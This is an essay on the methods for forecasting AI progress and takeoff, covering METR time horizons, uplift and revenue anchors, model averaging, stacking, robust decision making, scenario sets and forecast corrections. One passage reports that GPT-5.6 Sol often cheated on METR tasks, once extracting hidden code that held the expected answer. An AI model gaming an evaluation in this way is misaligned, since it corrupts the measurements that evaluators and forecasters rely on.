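METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI system, it fits an S-shaped curve relating the system's success rate to the time people take, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well while the AI fails many of the long tasks. Once the AI passes most of them, the 50% point depends on a few results.

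By early 2026 METR was close to this point. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that there were few of the longest tasks, and that the figures for how long they take humans were more often guesses. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

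OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
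| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | — |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by at least a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of earlier systems. That is sensible for assessing Sol's risks, but a forecaster can't use the judgement as evidence that the trend has continued, because it was partly based on the trend.

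The method also has subtler faults. Kokotajlo points out that an AI can improve on some tasks and get a shorter horizon, because of how the curve fits the results. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, noted that METR's human times come only from people who succeeded. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person needs an hour, it counts as a one-hour task.

These faults matter more as horizons grow, and longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to pay people to spend days or weeks on each one. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters then couldn't tell steady growth from a rise towards infinity, just when the difference began to matter. In the calculation above, the horizon after a year was 128 hours with steady growth and 167 hours with superexponential growth, and METR's 2026 tasks couldn't reliably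 measure either.

METR is still trying to measure AI capabilities, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the full title, they also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI was weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR also asked AI systems to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

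Other results on judgement are more favourable to AI. Halstead cites preliminary work by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But those tasks had answers that the testers could check, unlike the task of inventing a useful evaluation. A model with a single variable for research taste can't represent an AI that is expert at the checkable tasks but poor at inventing evaluations.

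A newer measure, which estimates how long a task AI can do without first writing out its reasoning, has reached the same ceiling. Using data up to April 2026, its developers forecast a time horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and half an hour by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough range of eight minutes to an hour for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The forecast failed within months, and Astra did so well on the tasks that a confident estimate is no longer possible.

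Companies' records of real work have no such ceiling yet. OpenAI says its coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success on the longer tasks is now higher than it was on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at that success rate has roughly doubled in about eight months. But these results are far below METR's figures, which supports Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. The records also don't show a clean trend, because staff may give AI different tasks as it improves.

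The AI Futures Model needs a working measure of ability to define its central quantity, effective compute, as well as to supply data. Effective compute depends on how much training compute two methods need to reach equal ability, which has no meaning if ability can't be measured. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project switched its website's main display to the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2026. It also said that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability was becoming harder to defend.

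### Adding coding uplift and revenue

The same update made the model less dependent on time horizons by also using coding uplift and revenue to estimate how much effective compute AC requires.

A simplified version of the uplift anchor assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which puts AC 21 months away, in about May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

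| Changed estimate | Months until AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 |

The level that AC requires makes little difference here, though it matters a great deal with time horizons. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether AC requires a horizon of one month or a hundred years, and at four months per doubling, it takes 41 months to get from one to the other. Kwa had already argued in his METR research note that more direct measures such as uplift could give much tighter estimates.

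Today's uplift is hard to measure. METR thought its study's range of 1.04 to 1.2 was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may overestimate their speed-up, which they put as high as twelvefold in informal polls in October. METR considered those polls very weak evidence. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If six people with AI are worth ten without it, as that answer suggests, the uplift in research labour is about 1.7.

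Exaggeration matters less for the doubling time. If staff always report twice the true gain, the gain still appears to double at the right speed. Anthropic's survey results rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the subject of the later survey, was ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers. The two surveys may not be comparable, because the earlier one covered only heavy users of Claude Code.

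A commenter on the update asked why any speed-up should make a company willing to dismiss its programmers. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the rest, uplift is 20, but the work never gets finished without the people. This is a good objection to the simplified version. In the full model, the curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do has a ceiling above 100%, so it eventually reaches 100% and AI can do them all. The model can therefore reach AC, but this doesn't prove that AI will, because the group chose the ceiling in the belief that AI will eventually do every coding task.

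For the revenue anchor, the group fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group then guessed what a company's annualized revenue would be when it reached AC. They expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At that pace, a guess that is ten times too high makes the forecast date for AC 14 to 17 months too late. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers, and the anchor doesn't include either.

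Each of the three forecasters chose weights for the anchors, and the model combines the anchors' forecasts in those proportions. Uplift got the most weight because the level required for AC is clearer and uplift's growth seems closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does. The weights therefore come from the forecasters' judgement, rather than from data, about which measure is least likely to mislead.

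All three anchors gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. He also tried the rougher method of scaling *AI 2027* to 75% of its speed. This puts AC in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast one month earlier.

The agreement makes it less likely that a fault peculiar to time horizons distorted the forecast. But the three results aren't independent, because the same people chose all the parameters. They admitted that they might have favoured their existing views without realising it, and Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The anchors also share the rest of the model, including its forecasts of compute and its equations for how much AI speeds up research, so an error there would move all three dates together. Less than three months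 after the close agreement in August, METR's study of Anthropic implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model.

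## What do several models, or scenarios without probabilities, add?

The AI Futures Model's three anchors share the same equations. A forecaster who distrusts those equations needs a model built differently, and then a way to combine two models that disagree.

### Averaging models by how well they fit

The standard method is Bayesian model averaging. It gives each model a weight and adds up the weighted forecasts. If y is the data so far and M₁, M₂ and so on are the models, the probability of an event X is

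P(X | y) = P(X | M₁, y) × P(M₁ | y) + P(X | M₂, y) × P(M₂ | y) + …

Bayes' rule supplies the weight P(M₁ | y), which is the model's probability in light of the data.

Suppose model A has strong feedback from AI to research and gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance. Model B has a tight compute bottleneck and gives it 10%. With equal weights, the average is 30%. AI then makes a year of progress to which A had given a 20% chance and B only 5%. A's weight rises to

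0.5 × 20% / (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%) = 80%.

If the evidence leaves each model's own forecast unchanged, the new average is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. The forecaster has updated on the evidence without ruling out B.

The weights also depend on the width of each model's priors, even when that width hardly affects the estimates within a model. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. A prior ten units wide is already almost flat over that range, so widening it to a hundred units barely changes the estimate. But it cuts the model's weight to roughly a tenth of what it was, because more of the prior probability now falls on values that don't fit the data. A takeoff forecaster who widens a prior to allow for an unknown factor therefore also lowers that model's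 weight against a rival with narrower priors, even if those narrower priors are overconfident.

### When none of the models is right

The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations that can arise when comparing a set of models. In a closed set, one of the models is the true process, though nobody knows which. In an open set, the true process is missing and nobody can write it down. In an intermediate case, the statistician has a fuller model in mind but uses simpler ones for convenience. Takeoff models form an open set. Adding a catch-all hypothesis doesn't close it in practice, because a catch-all makes no predictions to average with those of the other models.

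Averaging was designed for closed sets, in which one of the models is true. In an open set, as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model whose probabilities come closest to the true ones, however bad it is. The weights can look decisive even when no model is better than another. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example with two models of a coin, one giving heads a 20% chance and the other 80%. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% model by four, and every tail divides them by four. If the odds start even, then after 55 heads and 45 tails they are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The forecaster would be almost certain of a false model and would give heads about an 80% chance on the next toss. In a hundred tosses of a fair coin, one model or the other gains a lead at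 least this large about 37% of the time.

This happens outside textbooks too. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents prominent cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience where one model received nearly all the probability, although other measures of fit showed little difference between the candidates.

Averaging may still be useful in an open set. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites the argument that a mixture of several wrong models can approximate the truth better than any one of them. The main objection it reports is that the forecaster has to assign prior probabilities to models while knowing that none is true. The forecaster can respond by treating the weights as a ranking of the models on the list, but then A's 80% is no longer the probability that A is right, and the forecaster shouldn't quote it as one.

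### Weighting models by how well they predict

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead, which chooses the weights that would have given the best predictions. It has three steps:

1. Leave out one observation, fit each model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Choose the weights, none negative and together adding up to one, that make the weighted mixture's predictions as good as possible.

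With n observations and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the last step maximises

(1/n) × Σᵢ log [w₁ × p₁(yᵢ) + w₂ × p₂(yᵢ) + …],

where p₁(yᵢ) is the probability that model 1 gives to observation i when fitted without it. Earlier versions of stacking combined single best guesses, while Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) supplies a Bayesian justification for choosing models by this kind of test outside closed sets.

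For the coin with 55 heads in a hundred tosses, stacking gives the 80% model a weight of about 58% and the 20% model about 42%. The mixture's chance of heads is then 55%, far closer to the truth than 80%. Stacking works here because one model's estimate is too high and the other's is too low. If both estimates had been above 70%, no mixture could have reached 55%.

Stacking needs observations of whatever the forecaster wants to predict, and nobody has observed a takeoff. Forecasters could score takeoff models on past progress, but models that score well on it may still predict a takeoff poorly. For instance, the CES and Cobb-Douglas research functions gave almost the same results up to a doubling of research labour, so nearly any pair of weights would score about equally well on data from that range. But with a thousand times the labour, equal weights predict that research speeds up 9.8 times,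 while putting 90% of the weight on the CES function predicts 3.6 times.

Yao and colleagues would prefer to build a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases, as the CES family contains Cobb-Douglas. They suggest stacking, which gives each model a weight, when building the larger model would take too much work. A pair of weights also doesn't show which number the forecasters disagree about.

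### How the three main takeoff models differ

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, an American funder. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Better software, better chips and higher spending all increase effective compute. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff would last about twelve years if it depended on rising human investment alone, and about five if AI also automated research and the economy. The median over many runs with varying inputs is about three years.

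Davidson then adjusted the output using his own judgment, mainly because the model leaves out sudden jumps in progress and various delays. He kept the median at about three years but moved the 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th from 12.5 to 20. Unlike Lifland's adjustments of December 2025, this widened the forecast in both directions without making takeoff faster or slower overall.

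Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is more of an economic model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. Investment therefore depends on what the planner expects AI to earn. In an optional version, the planner doesn't know how much automation a given amount of compute will make possible. It starts with a list of possible curves relating the two and discards each one that fails to match events. This method is safe in the simulation because the simulated economy follows one of the curves on the list, but real investors can't be sure that their list includes the right curve.

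| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | Speeds up as AI automates tasks | Depends on investment | Separate variables for coding and research taste |
| Better chips | Speeds up as AI automates tasks | Depends on investment | Growth in compute is an input |
| Wider economy | Automation raises output and spending on AI | Automation raises output, which funds AI | No variable |
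| Training data as a separate input | No | No | No |
| Different kinds of algorithmic progress | Combined in effective compute | Combined in effective compute | Combined in effective compute |
| Government action that responds to AI progress | No | No | No |

The table's last three rows list omissions common to all the models. GATE's developers warn that leaving out data could make its dates too early. They also explain that effective compute is a single number, so it can't distinguish algorithmic advances that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those that make new abilities possible. This could make the dates too early or too late. Users can cap training runs in GATE to imitate regulation, but they have to set the cap themselves.

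Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Suppose a shortage of data will delay superintelligence by two years and no model includes it. If the models are otherwise perfect, each gives a date of T − 2, where T is the true date. Any weights that add up to one then give

w₁(T − 2) + w₂(T − 2) + w₃(T − 2) = T − 2.

Errors that differ between models partly cancel, so the average can look much more precise and still be two years early. Seeing the models agree would encourage forecasters to narrow their range.

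The models also have common origins. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson combined Cotra's biological anchors with economic models of automation. Epoch AI wrote the code for his model and ran its simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, two years before it published GATE. Davidson also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for feedback. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own model represents research quite differently, but all three groups became used to thinking of AI progress as growth in effective compute, so they are less likely to notice what this leaves out.

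A forecaster also can't average the published results, because they cover different periods. Davidson's three-year takeoff begins when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. A takeoff in the AI Futures Model begins when AI fully automates coding at one company and ends with superintelligence, which is beyond Davidson's endpoint. Davidson expected the step from his endpoint to superintelligence to take less than a year.

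A better use of several models is to estimate with one what another leaves out. Lifland, for example, used his judgement to adjust his forecast towards a faster takeoff because his model lacks automated chipmaking. Davidson's model includes automated hardware research, so a forecaster could run it with and without that feedback and compare the difference with Lifland's adjustment. The comparison would be rough because the two models measure different intervals, but it would be based on a modelled mechanism.

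### Testing policies without weighting the models

Robust decision making uses no weights. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for long-term problems such as climate policy. It is for deep uncertainty, in which the people involved in a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model and its inputs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the method to several climate-economy models without giving any of them a probability.

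The method starts from a decision rather than a forecast. Suppose a government wants a testing regime for advanced AI to be in force before superintelligence arrives. Building the regime takes a year, and the government is inclined to wait until AI has automated coding. The analysis would go as follows:

1. Define failure, in this case as superintelligence arriving before the regime is ready.
2. Run the policy through many combinations of model structures and parameter values, including unlikely ones.
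3. Collect the runs in which the policy fails.
4. Search those runs for a short description of what they have in common.
5. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, and run everything again.

Here the policy fails whenever takeoff lasts less than a year. Davidson has done part of the fourth step for his own definition of takeoff. He found that takeoffs of under a year mostly came from either a small gap in effective compute and plenty of room to devote more of the world's chips to the largest training run, or AI having already automated much of AI research at the start. In the AI Futures Model, the description would probably be about how quickly research taste improves. The government would then have two sets of warning signs to watch for, without having to decide which model is better.

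It might respond by drafting the law and hiring staff now, leaving only three months of work for later. The following costs, in arbitrary units, are made up:

| Policy | Cost if takeoff is slow | Cost if takeoff is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for automated coding, then build | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Prepare now and finish later | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Build everything now | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A policy's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for the same future. If takeoff is fast, waiting costs 10 and building now costs 3, so waiting has a regret of 7. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two rules for choosing without probabilities. The max-min rule picks the policy with the best worst case, which here is building everything now. The min-max regret rule picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is preparing. The paper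 describes max-min as often too conservative, and in this example the rule ignores how much the government would save if takeoff is slow.

If a policy fails in 30% of runs, analysts should not treat that as a 30% probability of failure, because the percentage depends on how many fast takeoffs they chose to simulate. The method also shares the main weakness of averaging, because it can find only failures that at least one of the models can produce. Running all three takeoff models would not show that a policy fails when training data run short unless someone added that possibility by hand.

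### How two scenario sets were built

Scenario writers don't need equations, so they can include politics, theft and public anger. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five futures for officials to test policies against. The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties that were important and hard to predict, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

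The new set treats job losses and the adoption of AI as separate uncertainties, for a total of six, and scores each from 1 to 5. The scenarios range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows after 2028, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The office left out any response by the British government because the scenarios are meant for testing such responses. It also ruled estimates of likelihood out of scope.

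The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar method for *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold or whether the leading powers have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with advice from 20 experts.

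CFG considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about every future and the decisions leading to it. But discarding a combination as implausible is a judgement about likelihood. CFG ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research. This removes 128 of the 512 combinations, in effect giving a quarter of them a probability of zero. CFG also left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, and it acknowledged that it was not excluding this future as unlikely. Readers could easily conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

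The British set has a similar gap. Its only scenario with a fast takeoff also has poorly controlled AI and little international cooperation. If a policy fails in that scenario, officials can't tell whether speed or poor control was responsible. The set also leaves out earlier dates. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI would match top experts at nearly everything before 2028. The most extreme British scenario has this happening at least a year later. Their forecast may be wrong, but a policy that works in all five British scenarios could still come too late in a future they consider about as likely as not.

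Scenario sets are also not fully independent of the models. CFG's advisers included Kokotajlo, Lifland, Davidson and a researcher from Epoch, and CFG based its upper limits on training compute partly on *AI 2027*. Such advisers know the subject well, but they are unlikely to suggest a factor that is missing from all their models.

### Do decisions need odds?

A government can't prepare equally for everything, so it has to decide how seriously to take Take-Off. If nobody provides odds, officials may simply treat the five scenarios as equally likely. Take-Off then gets 20%. Had the office written eight scenarios instead, with three more slow ones, it would get 12.5%. With the made-up costs above, preparing is cheaper on average than waiting only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 14%:

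1 + 9p = 2 + 2p, so p = 1/7.

The number of scenarios in the report would therefore have determined the policy. This is the best argument for publishing odds, and it goes further than Lifland's point that every decision implies a forecast. Odds also let forecasters learn from mistakes. The AI Futures Model had given low odds to a large speed-up, which led its makers to look for a fault in November. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all its scenarios, so events could hardly show that the set was wrong.

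Defenders of scenarios can cite the same episode. A government that trusted the model's figure of less than 4% in August would have had good reason to ignore a speed-up that the modellers believed in by November. Precise odds from a faulty model may be worse than none if they stop people from preparing. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) adds that experienced practitioners in many fields routinely make critical decisions without calculating expected outcomes. They make systems sturdier or shorten the time needed to react, which can help even when nobody can forecast what will happen.

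The two sides are closer than they seem, because a decision rarely needs exact probabilities. Preparing is the best policy when the chance of a fast takeoff is between about 14% and 50%, and building everything now is best only above 50%. Lifland gave takeoffs of under a year a 30% chance in December 2025, and Davidson's adjusted figures imply slightly more than 20% for his own definition of takeoff. Both estimates fall within that range, so the two could disagree about the numbers and still recommend the same policy. The assumed losses deserve at least as much debate, because raising the loss from being unprepared for a fast takeoff from 10 units to 20 lowers the threshold for preparing to about 6%.

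## How can a forecaster tell that a new structure is needed?

A forecaster rarely gets direct proof that a model's equations are wrong. The evidence is usually a series of bad forecasts, and most bad forecasts have simpler explanations, such as an outdated input.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model shows how large an error inputs alone can cause. When he published it in 2023, his settings gave 2040 for human-level AI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer figures the same equations give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. By comparison, rebuilding the April 2025 timelines model moved its date by about five years, at most three of which came from new structure. The Full Takeoff Model's new dates are forecasts too, so the update doesn't show that its equations are right, but it does show that a forecaster who doubted the 2040 date should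 have checked the inputs first.

### Four warning signs

One sign of a structural fault is that the forecaster has to move a parameter the same way at every update. Suppose the time horizon's first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time re-estimates it after every two doublings and gets 5.7 months, then 4.6, then 3.7. Each estimate is 19% below the last, so she could have predicted the third from the first two. Since the doubling time changes predictably, she should replace the constant with an equation for how it changes.

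A poor first guess can produce similar revisions for a while. Suppose the doubling time is a constant four months, but she starts at six and gives that guess the same weight as each new reading. Her estimates go to 5, 4.7, 4.5 and 4.4 months. These revisions soon shrink, whereas in the superexponential case each one cuts the estimate by the same percentage. A run of small revisions can even be correct. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 10% chance each year should move the forecast slightly later every year that none comes.

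The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in all three updates of 2026. It presented the first 2026 update as a sign that it updates in both directions. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would agree a quarter of the time, so their agreement proves little. The sizes of the revisions are more worrying, because one would expect them to shrink as a forecaster closes in on the right value, and Lifland's November revision, of about three years, was the largest of the three.

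Another sign is a pattern in the errors. Noise puts forecasts too high about as often as too low. A steady gap in one direction suggests a wrong starting level, and a widening gap suggests a wrong growth rate. A gap that opens only once AI passes some level of ability suggests a missing process. But larger errors alone are weak evidence. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) notes that a model's accuracy can change because economic shocks have become larger or smaller, so a forecast failure isn't necessarily a reason to abandon the model.

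Forecasters should also worry when several models fit the past equally well but disagree about the future, as titotal's accelerating curves did. Any one of them may still be right, but the forecast depends on an assumption that the data haven't tested, and a wider prior within one model will understate the uncertainty. The untested assumption may be about what a measurement means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can agree on future benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some consider benchmarks a worse guide to it. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up, so better benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle that dispute.

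The clearest sign that a model needs a new structure is a factor that depends on the model's own state, such as a chance of interruption that rises with AI capability. Retraining time is a technical example, since a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from most improvements in its training methods. A month of training hardly matters if software efficiency doubles once a year, but if efficiency could double every two weeks, training would take twice as long as finding the improvements. The AI Futures Model left this delay out until August 2026, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lowering the rate of software progress couldn't have had the same effect, because it would also have slowed progress in the years before takeoff, when the retraining delay matters little.

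### Correcting a forecast without explaining the error

Economists have long dealt with forecasts that keep missing in the same direction. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, assume that every economic model is wrong in ways its users don't know about, and that the economy sometimes shifts without warning. A location shift is a change in the average around which a series moves. In their work, these shifts are the main cause of systematic forecast failure, and omitted variables are much less harmful.

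A short equation shows why. Let

y = θ + β(z − κ) + noise,

where θ is the average of y, κ is the average of z, and β is the effect of z on y. A forecaster who has never heard of z leaves it out. Her forecasts become less precise, but they aren't too high or too low on average, because the deviations of z from its average cancel out. If θ then shifts, every forecast misses by the size of the shift, on average, until she changes her estimate of θ. The same thing happens to a colleague who included z and knew β exactly. So an incomplete model can forecast well for years, and a complete one can fail overnight.

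This should reassure takeoff forecasters only a little. Omitting a factor is harmless as long as the factor stays near its past average, but a takeoff would push many factors far from theirs.

*Forecasting* (2020) explains that many economic models also include a pull towards a long-run average, which makes them slow to recover from a shift. Suppose unemployment averages 5% and closes half of any gap from that average each year. If the average rises to 8% and unemployment reaches it, a model that still uses 5% predicts 6.5% for the following year. It repeats that prediction every year that unemployment stays at 8%. On a chart, each forecast starts from the latest figure and bends back towards the old average, so the failed forecasts stick out like a hedgehog's spines. Timberlake, a distributor of statistical software, shows such graphs for British official forecasts of productivity and the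 European Central Bank's forecasts of core inflation.

The usual remedy is an intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds a recent forecast error to the next forecast to put it "back on track" (*Seeing into the Future*). In the example, the last forecast was 1.5 percentage points too low, so she adds 1.5 points to the next forecast of 6.5% and gets the correct 8%. She doesn't need to know whether the average rose because of automation, a change in benefits or a new way of counting the unemployed.

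Models of British economic growth fitted to fifty years of data made large errors during the recession after 2008, while the same models with an intercept correction avoided significant failure. The correction did not improve forecasts of British unemployment in the following years, when there was no comparable shift to correct.

Correcting a forecast by its latest error also adds the noise in that error. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the average has shifted by δ, the expected squared error is σ² + δ² without the correction and 2σ² with it. The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than σ. *postshock* (2026) reports the same trade-off from Clements and Hendry (1996), where corrections reduced bias but could make the errors more variable.

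The correction can also make forecasts worse when a shock is brief. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) used past errors to correct forecasts of unemployment, output, industrial production and prices. This helped when the evaluation left out the pandemic. With 2020 to 2022 included, uncorrected forecasts did better, probably because the enormous errors of early 2020 soon reversed. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) instead corrects forecasts of 2021 inflation using the errors a simple model would have made in the inflationary episode that began in 1978. The paper describes its choice of episode as somewhat arbitrary, and takeoff forecasters have no earlier takeoff to use in this way.

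Forecasters can still correct the quantities they observe along the way. If AI's time horizon turns out to be twice what the model predicted, adding one doubling brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time. This correction is enough if companies made a one-time gain by adopting a better training method and growth then continued as before. If the growth rate has changed, the next measurement will be further from the original forecast, and the correction will have to grow at every update. Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes differs from these corrections because nobody has yet observed an error in the date of the Automated Coder.

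A corrected forecast may also be accurate for reasons that its makers don't understand. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, argue that a failed forecast doesn't necessarily discredit the model, but almost inevitably discredits the story published with the forecast and the policies based on that story. An unexplained correction may be good enough for someone who only wants next year's time horizon, but it is no use to a government asking how a limit on chips would change the forecast, because the answer depends on the mechanism.

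### Does one slower pace explain AI 2027's misses?

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, they expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality was moving as fast as the scenario. If the scenario had the right events at the wrong speed, most measures should have lagged by a similar proportion. They didn't:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
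| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.17 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure of 65% averages very different results and depends on how they are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, so they sensibly prefer the category average, which keeps compute forecasts from dominating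 the grade.

The time-horizon figure also depends on the baseline, which here is a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. Measured against the faulty curve on the *AI 2027* website instead, the pace was only 0.66.

The lowest figure, 0.17 for the research speed-up, is mostly an error about the starting point. The AI Futures Project explained that it wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a study in which early-2025 AI tools slowed programmers down. The group had therefore overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and by the end of the year AI had only reached roughly the level the group had assumed at the start. Similarly, if a runner starts 83 metres behind the assumed starting line and runs 100 metres, she seems to have covered only 17, but it would be wrong to predict that she will cover only 17 of the next 100. The forecaster should correct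 the starting point, which works like an intercept correction, and keep the predicted rate of progress.

The gap between test scores and revenue is harder to dismiss, because other forecasters missed in the same directions. Participants in a 2025 AI survey predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Slowing the scenario down would improve its forecast of test scores but worsen its forecast of revenue. A forecaster could instead change the parameter that links ability to revenue. If that parameter had to change at every update, it would be better to separate the ability to pass tests from the ability to do paid work in the model.

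Slowing the pace also doesn't show whether a missing event is late or will never happen. In the scenario, China has brought its AI companies together in one national effort by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this in August. The merger may be due later, as it would be at three-quarters speed, or Chinese leaders may have decided against it, in which case no change of pace would fix the prediction.

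The grading supports a mix of repairs, most of them small. The starting speed-up was wrong, and so was the relation between test scores and revenue. The narrow lead between companies is the strongest reason to add new structure, because the AI Futures Model follows only the leading company.

### The case against adding structure

Every new equation adds numbers that someone has to guess. Suppose a forecast is six months too early because it leaves out a factor. The forecaster adds the factor, but her estimate of the delay it causes is typically off by nine months in either direction. Her average squared error rises from 36 to 81, so the more complete model gives a worse date. The same trade-off arises with an intercept correction, but it applies only when she gives a single best date. If she publishes a probability distribution, an uncertain factor should make it wider, and leaving the factor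 out would make the forecast look more certain than it is.

Extra parameters also make it easier to mistake noise for a trend. Suppose the true number of doublings so far is 1, 2 and 3 in successive years, but noisy measurements give 1.0, 2.3 and 3.0. The best straight line predicts 6.1 for the sixth year, close to the true value of 6. A curve with one more parameter passes exactly through all three points but predicts 1.5, which would mean that AI had lost most of its gains. The perfect fit is no evidence for the curve, because a three-parameter curve can fit any three points.

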